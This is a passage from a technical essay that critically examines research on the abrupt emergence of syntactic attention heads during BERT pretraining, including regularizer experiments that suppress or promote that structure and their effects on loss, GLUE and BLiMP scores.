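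The agreement between the two measures is less impressive than it looks, because a peak in the squared gradient is close to a restatement of the drop in loss. With plain gradient descent and a small learning rate $\eta$, one step changes the loss by about:

$$\Delta L \approx -\eta \, \|\nabla L\|^2$$

The squared gradient must be largest when the loss falls fastest. This relation isn't exact in these runs because AdamW rescales the gradient for each parameter, but a steep drop would still tend to go with a large gradient. The squared gradient would peak whether or not the network had become more complex in any other sense.

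A third measure, the size of the network's weights, rises throughout training and starts rising faster at the capabilities onset, just when the other two begin to fall. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that complexity metrics can rank models in radically different ways, so whether the network "becomes simpler" after the capabilities onset depends on the metric.

Chen and colleagues interpret the rise in complexity between the onsets as a "memorization phase", in which the network rapidly takes in information, and the decline afterwards as compression. The terms come from the information bottleneck theory of deep learning, which Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, one of the paper's authors, helped develop with Naftali Tishby. On this theory, a network first absorbs a lot of detail from its input and later discards whatever doesn't help with the task. The theory normally puts memorisation at the start of training,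 and Chen and colleagues note that finding such a phase in the middle is new. They still conclude that the complexity curves confirm the theory's two phases.

That conclusion seems too strong, because a rise in intrinsic dimension does not by itself show that a network is memorising. In the ordinary sense, a network memorises when it improves on its training text but not on new text. Here, however, the loss falls sharply on text outside the training set. And if the drop happens during the first pass through the corpus, the network has had little chance to see the same passage twice.

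Experiments with limited data also count against a link between ordinary memorisation and syntactic heads. For *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová trained a small BERT repeatedly on fixed sets of 5,000, 20,000 or 60,000 passages. On small sets, the network soon overfitted, learning the training passages at the expense of new text, and UAS didn't jump. UAS rose abruptly during training only on larger sets. "Memorization phase" is best read as a label for the rise in the chosen metrics.

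### Could the measurements create the jump?

Steady learning can look sudden when the score is all-or-nothing, as with UAS and BLiMP accuracy. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that this explains many apparent jumps in ability.

For their continuous version of UAS, Chen and colleagues used the average of the largest attention weights between grammatically linked words, which goes from roughly 0.05 to above 0.3. In place of BLiMP accuracy, they used the relative likelihood of the grammatical sentence:

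$$\frac{p}{p + \bar{p}}$$

where $p$ belongs to the grammatical sentence and $\bar{p}$ to the ungrammatical one. Both substitutes still show an abrupt rise.

How much this proves for BLiMP depends on the sizes of the likelihoods. The fraction depends only on the difference between the two log-likelihoods. It is 0.05 when the grammatical sentence is 3 nats behind, 0.5 when the two are equal, and 0.95 when the grammatical sentence is 3 nats ahead. For the earlier example pair, which gains 0.1 nats every thousand steps, accuracy flips instantly, but the fraction takes 20,000 steps to rise from 0.27 to 0.73. A sudden rise in the fraction would therefore reflect a sudden change in the model's preferences.

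If the log-likelihoods differ by 20 or 30 nats, however, the fraction is practically 0 or 1, and its average is practically the same as accuracy. The plotted values suggest that many of the differences were smaller. They stay below 0.7 while accuracy reaches 74%, which means that many pairs must have fractions well short of 1. The test is therefore informative, though a plot of the log-likelihood differences themselves would be more so.

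A simpler reply is that the loss also drops sharply, and it has no threshold because it averages the logarithms of probabilities. The logarithm matters because a plain probability can appear to jump when the underlying change is steady. If a log-probability rises by one nat per checkpoint from −12 to 0, the probability is still below 0.02 at −4, and nearly all of the visible rise comes in the last four checkpoints. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports a similar finding, but with plain probability: the probability of the right answer stays very small and then jumps between one checkpoint and the next. This is good evidence that the accuracy metric doesn't cause the jump, but weaker evidence that learning itself is sudden.

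Attention weights can also rise suddenly when a head's query–key comparisons grow steadily, because the head computes the weights by taking exponentials of those comparisons. But the network uses these weights to move information between words, so the jump would be a real change in the network, not a product of the scoring.

The optimiser might instead suddenly take longer steps, while the network changes at a constant rate per unit of distance moved in parameter space. Learning would then look fast when plotted against training steps. A change in the learning rate can't be the cause, since the drop comes well after the warm-up. If the rate declines to zero at step 1,000,000, as is usual, it changes by only about 1% between steps 20,000 and 30,000. But AdamW's steps also depend on the gradients, so their length can vary even when the learning rate barely changes.

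Chen and colleagues therefore redrew the curves against three other measures of progress:

- the overall size of the weights
- the straight-line distance of the weights from their starting values
- the length of the path that the weights have travelled

The loss, UAS and BLiMP accuracy still change abruptly on each of these axes. Path length is the least reliable axis because Chen and colleagues could add up only the straight-line distances between saved checkpoints, which leaves out any detours. The underestimate is likely to be larger where checkpoints are sparser, and they saved fewer checkpoints around the structure onset than at the beginning of training. That could compress the horizontal axis around the onset and make the jump look steeper than it was. The other two axes don't have this problem, so the objection about step length seems well answered for these runs.

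### Do other BERT runs show the same jump?

Three runs on one set-up are a small sample. The MultiBERTs collection is the obvious source of more. Sellam and colleagues trained its 25 BERT-Base models for two million steps each and released 28 intermediate checkpoints for five of them, one every 20,000 steps up to step 200,000 and one every 100,000 steps after that.

Chen and colleagues measured the same quantities on these five runs. By the first checkpoint after the start, at step 20,000, UAS has already risen and levelled off, BLiMP accuracy appears to have jumped as well, and the steepest part of the fall in loss is over. The runs are consistent with a sudden acquisition of grammar, but because these changes all fall within one checkpoint interval, the runs can't show whether UAS rises before BLiMP accuracy, or whether either rises abruptly.

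The timing varies. The MultiBERTs models finish at or before the point where Chen and colleagues' models begin, even though the architecture, batch size and learning rate were nearly the same. Chen and colleagues describe the MultiBERTs as the closer reproduction of BERT, with better results.

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues covered the missing interval by retraining the five MultiBERTs networks from their initial state on a similar corpus. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps up to step 20,000, and more often during the first 1,000. They then trained a simple classifier to predict linguistic information from the network's vectors, such as the type of grammatical relation linking each word to its parent. They didn't measure attention or BLiMP accuracy.

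The classifier's scores on grammatical relations rise steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, then climb slowly until about step 100,000. The loss on the masked words starts falling much earlier, after about 100 steps. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also calculated how many bits it would take to transmit the correct labels given the network's vectors, including the bits needed to describe the classifier. This measure, which has no threshold, improves over the same period. When they fine-tuned whole networks from five checkpoints, the largest gains for most tasks again came between steps 1,000 and 20,000.

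These results confirm that BERT learns a great deal of grammar in a small part of its training, about 0.5% of two million steps. They are weaker evidence of a sudden jump. In Chen and colleagues' runs, the drop lasts from step 20,000 to step 30,000, half as long as all the training before it. A rise spread over steps 1,000 to 10,000, a tenfold increase in training, can look steep on a logarithmic axis and still be fairly gradual.

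The retrained networks also learn grammar during the warm-up, while the learning rate rises from a tenth of its maximum to the full value. Chen and colleagues could rule out the warm-up as a cause because their drop came after it, but that argument doesn't apply to these runs. The amount of text doesn't explain the difference in timing. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues trained on pairs of sentences, which are much shorter than 512 tokens, so their networks had processed only about 133 million tokens by step 10,000. Chen and colleagues' networks needed roughly twenty times as many to reach the structure onset.

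Several differences might matter. Besides filling gaps, the retrained networks had to judge whether one sentence followed another, as the original BERT did. The training text and software also differed. No experiment has separated these factors, so the figure of 20,000 steps describes Chen and colleagues' set-up and can't be assumed to hold for BERT in general.

Chen and colleagues also accept that the breakthroughs might vanish "under the correct architecture and optimizer settings", citing earlier work in which sudden transitions arose from poor training settings that made optimisation unstable. The instability in their own runs after step 300,000 and the low BLiMP scores are some reason to take this possibility seriously.

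*Attention Head Specialization* partly addresses this by training the small BERT at four learning rates, from half to four times Chen and colleagues' value, with two seeds for each. Syntactic attention emerged and then levelled off at all four, so the heads don't depend on one particular learning rate, although the rate affected how much training text the network needed. But all of these runs used AdamW with a warm-up of 1,000 steps, and they show more about whether the heads form than about how abruptly they form. A different optimiser or a longer warm-up might still produce the same heads gradually.

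## What happens when the structure is suppressed or promoted throughout training?

So much changes at once in the baseline runs that the order of events doesn't show what depends on what. Chen and colleagues therefore penalised attention between grammatically linked words throughout training in one set of runs and rewarded it throughout training in another.

Tests on a finished network can't replace this experiment. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) redirected four subject-finding heads in a trained GPT-2 to the wrong noun. This had only a limited effect on the model's predictions, but they note that such heads may have mattered more earlier in training.

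### The syntactic regularizer

A regularizer is a term added to the loss to steer training towards certain solutions. This one depends on which words are grammatically linked, so Chen and colleagues used spaCy, a language-processing program, to produce a dependency parse of every sentence in Wikipedia. Researchers call such machine-made labels "silver standard" because they contain more mistakes than careful human annotation. Chen and colleagues mention parses only for Wikipedia, so it is unclear how the term applied to the passages from books.

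Each linked pair of words gets a score:

$$\gamma(i, j) = \max_{h} \alpha^{(h)}_{ij} + \max_{h} \alpha^{(h)}_{ji}$$

Here $h$ runs over all 144 heads in the twelve layers. The first term is the largest attention weight from word $i$ to word $j$ in any head, and the second is the largest in the opposite direction, so the highest possible score is 2. In the invented head A from earlier, the weight from "nests" to "builds" is 0.60 and the weight from "builds" to "nests" is 0.45. If no other head has a larger weight in either direction, the pair scores 1.05. The two maxima can come from different heads, so if another head had a weight of 0.70 from "builds" to "nests", the score would be 1.30.

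The new loss is the ordinary one plus the sum of these scores, multiplied by a constant:

$$L = L_{\text{MLM}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j) \in D} \gamma(i, j)$$

$D$ contains every parent–child pair in the passage, one for each word that isn't a root. When $\lambda$ is positive, strong attention between linked words raises the loss, so training suppresses it. A negative $\lambda$ reverses this effect, so training promotes such attention.

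Suppose a passage of 512 tokens has 400 linked pairs with an average score of 1.2. With $\lambda$ = 0.001, the penalty adds 400 × 1.2 × 0.001 = 0.48 nats, which is large compared with the baseline's loss of 1.77 nats at step 100,000. An untrained network spreads its attention almost evenly, with about 0.002 on each token, so at the start of training the penalty would be less than 0.01 nats, while the ordinary loss is about 10. The penalty therefore becomes substantial only once some head begins to link the right words.

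These amounts also depend on passage length. The term as printed is a sum over pairs, while the ordinary loss is an average over hidden tokens. The same $\lambda$ would therefore give a much milder penalty on single sentences.

### Which heads the penalty reaches

Chen and colleagues take the maximum over heads because heads specialise. If one head puts an attention weight of 0.60 on the correct parent and the other 143 put 0.01 on it, the average is 0.014, compared with 0.010 if no head had specialised. The specialised head would therefore have little effect on a penalty based on the average, but it raises the maximum from 0.01 to 0.60.

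The maximum also means that, for each pair and direction, the score's gradient acts directly on only the head with the largest weight, through its queries and keys. The gradient also reaches the layers below, because they produce the vectors from which the queries and keys are calculated. Under suppression, the penalty lowers the leading head's weight until another head has the largest, and then acts on that one. The score therefore stays low only if the weights on the pair are low in all 144 heads.

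Promotion is much less demanding than suppression, since one strong head in each direction is enough for the full reward and the rest can do something else. It does favour splitting the work between heads. "Builds" has two children, "bird" and "nests", and a single head can't put a weight close to 1 on both because its weights from "builds" add up to 1, but two heads can take one each. The formula ignores relation labels, though, so it doesn't require one head to handle subjects and another to handle objects.

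How hard the term pushes depends on the current weight. If $s_{ij}$ is the query–key comparison that the head turns into a weight, then

$$\frac{\partial \alpha_{ij}}{\partial s_{ij}} = \alpha_{ij}(1 - \alpha_{ij})$$

The derivative of an attention weight w with respect to its own score is w(1 − w), which is about 0.002 for an untrained head and 0.24 when the weight is 0.60. A reward on the weight therefore starts weak and gets stronger as the weight grows towards a half. The reward itself could make attention rise more abruptly in a promoted run, so these runs are poor evidence about why the heads form suddenly in ordinary training.

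The penalty depends on how strongly a head links a word to its parent, whereas the UAS depends only on whether that link is the strongest. A head with a weight of 0.05 on the parent and 0.04 on every other word would find the parent every time and incur almost no penalty, so the formula didn't guarantee a low UAS in the suppressed runs. Chen and colleagues also measured UAS on separate material, using newspaper text with the Penn Treebank's parses instead of the Wikipedia parses from spaCy. The regularizer changed the UAS in the intended direction there too.

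### The scores at 100,000 and 300,000 steps

Chen and colleagues trained each version with three random seeds. The table gives the averages across seeds, with standard errors. The reported loss excludes the added term.

| Model | Step | Loss | GLUE average | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100,000 | 1.77 ± 0.01 | 74% ± 1 | 74% ± 2 |
| Suppressed | 100,000 | 2.02 ± 0.01 | 69% ± 2 | 67% ± 3 |
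| Promoted | 100,000 | 2.39 ± 0.03 | 59% ± 1 | 74% ± 1 |
| Baseline | 300,000 | 1.55 ± 0.00 | 74% ± 1 | 75% ± 5 |
| Suppressed | 300,000 | 1.76 ± 0.02 | 73% ± 0 | 62% ± 5 |
| Promoted | 300,000 | 2.17 ± 0.04 | 63% ± 4 | 77% ± 1 |

Suppressing the structure and promoting it both make the model worse at predicting masked tokens. At step 100,000, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct tokens is 17% in the baseline, 13% under suppression and 9% under promotion. BLiMP accuracy is lower than the baseline only under suppression.

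Three seeds are enough to be confident about the loss. The suppressed model's loss at step 100,000 is 0.25 nats above the baseline's, which is about 18 times the standard error of the difference. The BLiMP averages are much less certain. With three runs, a 95% confidence interval for an average extends 4.3 standard errors each way, because so few runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. With a standard error of 5 points, the baseline's 75% at step 300,000 would have an interval extending more than 20 points each way. That standard error also implies a standard deviation of nearly 9 points between runs that differ only in their seed.

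Chen and colleagues report that the suppressed model's BLiMP accuracy is significantly lower than the others' at step 100,000. They used a one-sided Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal spread and looks for a difference in one direction only. In the rounded figures, the gap to the baseline is 7 points with a standard error of 3.6, a ratio of 1.9, but significance at the 5% level would need a ratio of about 2.2. The unrounded figures presumably reach that threshold. At step 300,000 the gap is larger, at 13 points, but so is its standard error, at 7, and the ratio is similar, at about 1.8. The later comparison uses the same runs, so it isn't an independent replication.

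These numbers alone make the fall in BLiMP accuracy probable but far from certain. The shape of the learning curves is further evidence for it.

### Training without syntactic heads

In the suppressed runs, neither UAS nor BLiMP accuracy makes a sudden jump. Chen and colleagues mark the structure onset and the capabilities onset on the other models' curves but not on the suppressed model's, because, judging by the shape of the curves, neither is clearly visible. The loss has an early break at about step 6,000, which suggests a different way of learning, and then declines much more gradually than in the baseline.

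In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, a plain-language essay on the paper she co-wrote, Naomi Saphra describes the suppressed model's grammar as "persistently poor" throughout training. Some ability remains, since the model's 67% accuracy at step 100,000 is clearly better than guessing, even with the wide intervals from three seeds. At step 300,000 its average is 62%, close to the 61.2% of the 5-gram model that Warstadt and colleagues tested, which only counts short word sequences. The two models get their scores by different methods, so the match may be a coincidence, but it does mean that the suppressed model's remaining accuracy needn't reflect much grammar.

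The penalty also leaves ways to pass on information about a word's parent. Ten heads that each put a weight of 0.10 on the parent incur the same penalty as one head that does so, since only the largest weight counts, but together they could convey a good deal about it. Information can also travel in two steps, from the parent to a third word in one layer and from there to the child in the next. The suppressed model therefore lacks strong direct attention between linked words, but some grammatical information may still get through.

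The table contains some evidence against the idea that suppression lowers BLiMP scores simply by slowing all learning, though Chen and colleagues don't make the comparison. The suppressed model's loss at step 300,000 is 1.76, nearly the same as the baseline's 1.77 at step 100,000. If suppression only made the network learn three times more slowly, these two checkpoints should be about equally good at grammar, but the suppressed model scores 62% and the baseline 74%. The standard error of that difference is more than 5 points, so this comparison has the same weakness as the others that involve BLiMP.

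At step 300,000, the promoted model predicts hidden words far worse than the suppressed model, with a loss of 2.17 against 1.76, and does worse on GLUE. But it scores 77% on BLiMP, compared with 62% for the suppressed model, a gap nearly three times its standard error. Grammatical accuracy in these runs correlates with the attention structure rather than with the general quality of the network.

This comparison is also evidence against the idea that any interference with attention would damage grammar. Both versions of the regularizer distort the attention weights and raise the loss, but only the version that removes the links between grammatical neighbours lowers BLiMP accuracy. The control is imperfect because the penalty may disturb things that the reward does not.

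Blocking a structure during training doesn't always do harm. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra gives the example of image classifiers, in which some neurons respond strongly to only one kind of picture, such as cats. The classifiers improved when researchers stopped these neurons from developing, even though the neurons seem essential. BERT could also have learned grammar just as well without syntactic heads, but it didn't in the suppressed runs.

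Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is "necessary" for grammatical capabilities to develop. Their results support this for the sharp rise in BLiMP accuracy, in this architecture and with this amount of training. Aoyama and Wilcox also got lower BLiMP scores when they applied a similar penalty to a two-layer GPT-2. But "necessary" is too strong if it covers all grammatical ability, because a network trained under the penalty still does better than chance.

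### GLUE scores nearly recover

At step 100,000, the suppressed model scores 69% on GLUE, 5 points behind the baseline. By step 300,000 it has risen to 73%, while the baseline is still at 74%. But the suppressed model's lag in BLiMP accuracy does not narrow over the same period.

Fine-tuning may be one reason GLUE scores recover and BLiMP accuracy doesn't. Chen and colleagues describe a conventional fine-tuning procedure and don't mention the regularizer. If they left it out, the network's attention could reorganise while it learned from the labelled examples. BLiMP is scored without fine-tuning, so the attention can't change before that test.

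The tasks differ as well. Judging whether a film review is positive depends much more on which words it contains than on which noun is the subject of which verb, so a network could do well with only a rough representation of sentence structure. Only one of GLUE's nine tasks involves judging whether sentences are acceptable English.

Chen and colleagues believe that certain capabilities depend on the attention structure, "although the model eventually discovers alternative ways to represent some of them". The GLUE results fit this view. In the baseline runs, the GLUE average and UAS jumped together, but a model can reach most of that GLUE performance later without the jump in UAS. The heads may therefore have been a quick way to reach it, but not the only way.

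### Promotion helps early and hurts later

When training rewards the structure, UAS jumps earlier than in the baseline. BLiMP accuracy then jumps earlier too, as Saphra stresses in her essay. This is the most direct sign in these runs that grammatical ability depends on the structure. Suppression could lower BLiMP accuracy just by damaging the network, but it's harder to see how general damage would make that accuracy jump sooner. The loss also improves faster at first.

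The advantage doesn't last. The promoted model's loss is 0.62 nats higher than the baseline's at both step 100,000 and step 300,000. Its GLUE score is 15 points lower at step 100,000 and 11 points lower at step 300,000, though the standard error has grown to 4 points by then.

This increase in loss is surprisingly large. Promotion should constrain the network less than suppression, since it needs only one strong head per pair in each direction, yet it raises the loss more than twice as much. The strength of the reward may partly explain this. Chen and colleagues state a $\lambda$ of 0.001 for suppression but give no value for promotion. If the reward had the same strength, then in the illustrative passage with 400 pairs it could never exceed 400 × 2 × 0.001 = 0.8 nats. A network whose pairs already scored 1.2 would receive 0.48 nats without changing, so it could gain at most another 0.32.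 That wouldn't make up for prediction getting worse by 0.62 nats, so even the modified loss would rise. Either the reward was stronger than this, or ordinary attention scores much less than 1.2 per pair, or the reward led training into a poor solution that it couldn't get out of.

Runs at several strengths would help distinguish these possibilities. A mild reward might speed up grammar learning with little downside, and testing only one strength can't rule that out.

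Chen and colleagues compare promotion to a curriculum that presents easy material first. In their view, syntactic attention is a simple strategy, and encouraging it early brings quick gains but makes a better strategy harder to find later. That may be right, but these runs can't confirm it because the reward stays on until the end. The late damage could instead come from the continuing pressure to attend to parents and children at step 200,000, when those heads might be more useful for something else. Removing the reward after the first jump would separate the two explanations.

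The extra structure does not clearly improve BLiMP accuracy. The promoted model matches the baseline at step 100,000, at 74%, and its two-point lead at step 300,000 is well within the error. This is striking because SpaCy's parser learned from sentences that people had annotated, so the reward passes on human knowledge of grammar throughout training, which an ordinary BERT doesn't get. The promoted model evidently learns to attend where the parses indicate, but its judgements about sentences are no better than those of a model that learned the links without parses.

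A possible explanation is that grammatical ability requires a certain amount of syntactic attention but gains little from more. The timing in the promoted runs offers some support for this. The capabilities onset still follows the structure onset in these runs, but it comes before UAS levels off, whereas in the baseline UAS levels off before BLiMP accuracy starts to climb. Chen and colleagues infer that the attention structure only has to reach some threshold and needn't be stable.

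However, a threshold alone can explain the baseline only if it lies right at the top of the steep rise in UAS, from about 10% to 40%, because BLiMP accuracy doesn't take off until that rise is over. If the threshold is lower, the network must learn something more after crossing it, for example in the later layers that use the heads' output. A fixed delay with no threshold would fit the promoted runs about as well, because the delay can run out before UAS stops climbing if the reward prolongs the climb. If there is a threshold, BLiMP accuracy should take off at a similar UAS in both sets of runs, whereas with a fixed delay it should take off a similar number of steps after the structure onset. Checkpoints saved every few hundred steps around the two onsets would be enough to compare these explanations.

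## What does a model learn instead, and why does brief suppression help?

A model trained under the penalty still learns a way to predict hidden words. Its loss drops sharply at about step 6,000, long before the baseline's drop at step 20,000, and for a while is lower than that of both the baseline and the promoted model. Chen and colleagues call this early drop the alternative strategy onset. The suppressed model presumably loses its advantage when the baseline's loss drops, since by step 100,000 its loss is 0.25 nats higher than the baseline's.

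They infer from this timing that syntactic attention competes with another useful strategy, so blocking syntactic attention lets the network learn that strategy sooner and better. If they are right, briefly suppressing syntactic attention at the very start of training might also improve an ordinary BERT.

Step 6,000 falls inside the warm-up, when the learning rate has reached only 60% of its maximum. Every run had the same warm-up, so it can't explain why the loss breaks early only under suppression. But the warm-up may well have influenced the exact step at which the loss breaks, and a different schedule could move it.

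### What the suppressed model gets from context

Suppose "My bird builds ugly nests" comes from a passage about garden birds, and "nests" is hidden. A network could predict the missing word from its grammatical neighbours, "builds" and "ugly". It could also rely on the presence of "eggs", "twigs" and "bird" anywhere in the passage. Chen and colleagues think the suppressed model does something like the second. They describe this strategy as using "long range semantic content" and compare it to a bag-of-words model, which uses the words of a text but ignores their order.

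Their main evidence comes from the short-extract test they also ran on the baseline. Each of the 1,000 extracts has $n + 1$ tokens, one of which is hidden. With $n$ = 3, the model might have to fill the gap in "bird ___ ugly nests" using only the three visible words.

In the suppressed runs, the probability of the correct token starts to rise at the alternative strategy onset, first for the longest segments and then for shorter and shorter ones, all within a fairly small window of training. A network that predicts from the topic would show this order, because ten words reveal much more about the topic than two. The baseline improves later and, as far as the checkpoints show, at every length at once.

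However, "long range" is a generous description, because the longest contexts in the plots are about ten tokens, shorter than many sentences. A ten-token context also usually includes the hidden token's nearest neighbours, so the test doesn't show that the model can predict the token without them. To separate the two strategies more cleanly, one could blank out the nearest five words on each side, keep the rest of a 512-token passage, and see which model's predictions get worse by more.

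The staggered gains may also explain why the suppressed model's loss falls so gradually after its early break. Ten improvements of 0.2 nats each would look like a steady slope on a loss curve if they came a thousand steps apart, but like a single drop of 2 nats if they came at the same step. Chen and colleagues suggest that a smooth loss curve can hide many small jumps. They are cautious about the contrast with the baseline because they saved fewer checkpoints around its structure onset, so gains that look simultaneous there might also have come one after another.

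In the baseline model, the nearest words get most of the attention, while in the suppressed model, distance predicts attention much less well. This is weak evidence about the alternative strategy, because the comparison comes from step 100,000, long after the early break, and the penalty would produce much of the difference by itself. Many words are next to their grammatical parents, so penalizing attention to parents also reduces attention to adjacent words, whatever the model does instead.

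A further measurement has a problem in the reporting. The entropy of a token's attention measures how widely the weights are spread:

$$H_i = -\sum_j \alpha_{ij} \ln \alpha_{ij}$$

Attention entropy is 0 if all the weight goes to one token, 2.3 nats if ten tokens share it equally, and 6.2 nats if all 512 do. In the text of their appendix, Chen and colleagues write that attention has higher entropy in the suppressed model than in the baseline, but in the caption to the plot of the same measurement, they write that it has lower entropy. "Higher" is probably a slip, because they conclude in the text that the model still focuses on a small number of tokens, which would follow only from lower entropy. But elsewhere they describe the alternative strategy as relying on context "more diffusely", which fits higher entropy better. Chen and colleagues revised the paper in March 2025 without resolving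 the conflict.

Even with the direction settled, the entropy would be hard to interpret. Clark and colleagues found that BERT's heads often attend to the separator. The separator isn't a word and has no grammatical parent, so a head can attend to it without penalty. If suppression led more heads to do this, average entropy would fall, and the low figure would reflect idle heads rather than a sharp focus on informative words.

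So the extracts support the view that the suppressed model depends less on immediate neighbours. There is little direct evidence that it uses meaning rather than word order or some other cue. None of these tests varies the meaning of the context while holding the rest fixed.

### Simplicity bias and competition

Chen and colleagues explain the competition by simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) found this bias in transformers trained on ordinary text, which learn interactions among a few tokens before interactions among many. The bias often helps, because simple patterns tend to generalize to new text, but it does harm when a simple pattern that works fairly well keeps the network from learning a better one.

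Learning a simple cue slows the learning of other cues because it shrinks the gradient of the loss. If a network choosing between two words gives the right one probability $p$, the derivative of the loss, $-\ln p$, with respect to that word's score is $-(1-p)$. At $p = 0.5$, this gradient has a magnitude of 0.5. Once a simple cue has raised $p$ to 0.9, the magnitude is only 0.1, so a second cue that would have worked on the same examples develops at about a fifth of the speed.

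Naomi Saphra told Quanta Magazine that she ran into something similar as an undergraduate, when she was training networks on messy social media text. The natural approach was to start them on tidier text, such as the *Wall Street Journal*. She came to think that an easy task early in training is "poison" at larger scales, because the network already tends to learn the easy thing and may then memorise exceptions to it.

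Some theoretical work also supports the idea that less simplicity bias can help a transformer. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with sharpness-aware minimisation, an optimiser that looks for parameter values where small changes barely raise the loss. In its analysis, a model trained with sharpness-aware minimisation learns the directions of variation in the data more evenly, which contributes to better results on new data.

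The account has some gaps when applied to BERT, though. At step 100,000, the geometric mean of the probabilities that the baseline assigns to the correct tokens is only 17%. The gradient is still nearly at full strength on most of the tokens the baseline predicts badly, so syntactic attention can't have used up the training signal for learning something else. Competition for heads seems more plausible to me than competition for gradient, or at least easier to reconcile with that figure. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so putting more weight on a neighbouring word leaves less for distant ones.

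The order of learning is harder to reconcile with the account. Chen and colleagues argue that syntactic attention must be simple because people can interpret it, and that networks therefore favour it early. Yet the alternative strategy appears at step 6,000 and syntactic attention at step 20,000. If networks learn simple things first, the alternative seems simpler. Guessing from an unordered collection of words also sounds simpler than following grammatical links.

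The training data also determine which grammatical rule simplicity bias favours, according to *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024). The paper discusses an earlier argument that transformers prefer rules based on sentence structure to rules based on word order because the structural rules are simpler. That argument doesn't explain why networks learn the structural rule after the word-order rule, or why some runs never settle on it.

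It is also unclear what holds the alternative back in the baseline. At step 6,000, the baseline's UAS is still around 10%, so there is hardly any syntactic attention for the alternative to compete with. If competition is the right explanation at all, the alternative must be competing with something else that the penalty removes. A plausible candidate is attention to nearby words in general, which the penalty also discourages. The early competition would then be between local and wide context, and would involve grammar only because grammatically related words tend to be close together.

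### Removing the penalty at different times

To test the competition idea, Chen and colleagues trained models with the usual penalty ($\lambda$ = 0.001) up to a chosen step, then released them by setting $\lambda$ to zero for the rest of training. They plotted release times up to step 50,000. The model released at step 3,000, after about 390 million tokens, had the lowest loss at step 100,000. The table compares this briefly suppressed model with the baseline, again with averages and standard errors over three seeds.

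| Model | Step | Loss | GLUE average | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100,000 | 1.77 ± 0.01 | 74% ± 1 | 74% ± 2 |
| Briefly suppressed | 100,000 | 1.75 ± 0.01 | 74% ± 0 | 75% ± 1 |
| Baseline | 300,000 | 1.55 ± 0.00 | 74% ± 1 | 75% ± 5 |
| Briefly suppressed | 300,000 | 1.55 ± 0.01 | 75% ± 1 | 76% ± 2 |

If the significance test is right, the improvement at step 100,000 is real but small. The loss falls by 0.02 nats, which raises the geometric mean of the correct tokens' probabilities from 17.0% to 17.4%. Chen and colleagues report the difference as significant, but on the rounded figures it is only 1.4 times its standard error, so its significance must depend on the unrounded figures. They also used the loss at this step to choose when to end the suppression. Picking the best of several noisy results tends to exaggerate its advantage, and testing release at step 3,000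 with new seeds would have avoided this.

The differences in GLUE and BLiMP scores are a point or less, too small to provide real confirmation. Most GLUE tasks do not improve markedly after brief suppression, although accuracy in most areas of BLiMP is highest when suppression is released early.

Briefly suppressing syntactic attention makes UAS jump earlier than in the baseline and rise further in the 5,000 steps after the onset. In some of the briefly suppressed models, UAS also stays steadier afterwards.

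Chen and colleagues suggest that the network learns associations between words more quickly under the penalty, and that these associations then make grammatical links easier to learn. This is plausible, since a head can find the object of "builds" more easily if the word vectors already reflect which things people and animals build. But the two strategies would then be cooperating, which doesn't fit well with the claim that they compete. Perhaps the alternative strategy helps the model learn syntax in small amounts but interferes when the model relies on it heavily.

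It's also unclear why such a weak penalty has any effect by step 3,000. Before the structure onset, the baseline's largest attention weights between linked words average roughly 0.05. At that level, the penalty for the earlier example passage with 400 linked pairs would be only about 0.04 nats. AdamW may be part of the explanation, because it rescales the gradient for each parameter, so a small but consistent gradient from the penalty can still change the queries and keys if their other gradients are weak.

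No one checked whether the penalty has to involve grammar. Penalizing attention between random pairs of words for 3,000 steps, with the pairs as far apart as syntactically related words, would show whether the benefit comes from delaying syntactic attention or from keeping attention off nearby words early in training.

Longer suppression has the opposite effect. The later suppression ends, the later and smaller the UAS jump is, and if it ends late enough, no clear jump occurs. Chen and colleagues conclude that once a network has gone through the alternative phase transition, it can't go through the syntactic one.

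The worst time to remove the penalty is during the alternative transition, around step 6,000. Models trained without the penalty from that point do worse on every measure than those for which it is removed earlier or later. On BLiMP, they have the lowest accuracy in every area of grammar except ellipsis, the omission of words that a reader can fill in. It's odd that models suppressed for longer do better than these.

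Chen and colleagues conclude from this that training settings in general shouldn't be changed during a phase transition, because a mistake then might do lasting damage. One kind of change at one transition is narrow evidence for such a general rule. Removing the penalty changes the network's training objective, whereas changing the learning rate, for example, does not. The network may have partly learned one strategy when the other suddenly becomes available, and end up with a poor version of both. Changing only the learning rate at step 6,000, or changing $\lambda$ at the baseline's structure onset, would test how general the effect is.

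### Allowing equal time after release

Comparing all the models at step 100,000 is unfair to those released late, because a model released at step 50,000 has had only 50,000 steps to develop syntactic attention freely. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured each model 50,000 steps after its release and found the same overall pattern.

This control is convincing evidence that long suppression does harm. The baseline needs only 20,000 steps from a random start to reach its structure onset, so 50,000 steps should be ample. The learning rate doesn't explain the harm either, since by step 50,000 it has fallen only about 4% from its peak. The comparison now favors a model released late, because it has had more training in total by the time it is measured, yet it still doesn't catch up in UAS.

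The control is less informative about the benefit of brief suppression. It compares a baseline at step 50,000 with the model whose suppression ended at step 3,000, measured at step 53,000. The briefly suppressed model has therefore had 6% more training, which alone could lower the loss by a few hundredths of a nat at this stage.

It is less clear how much late release harms the rest of the model. Chen and colleagues write in their introduction that suppression past the alternative strategy onset damages performance, but in discussing the release experiments they write that release after the transition does only "limited damage" to the loss, GLUE and BLiMP, even though the UAS jump never comes. If the damage to BLiMP is limited, a network can get much of its grammatical ability without a sudden rise in syntactic attention. It may still build up some of the structure slowly once the penalty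 is gone, so this wouldn't show that it can get that ability without syntactic heads.

### The advantage at 300,000 steps

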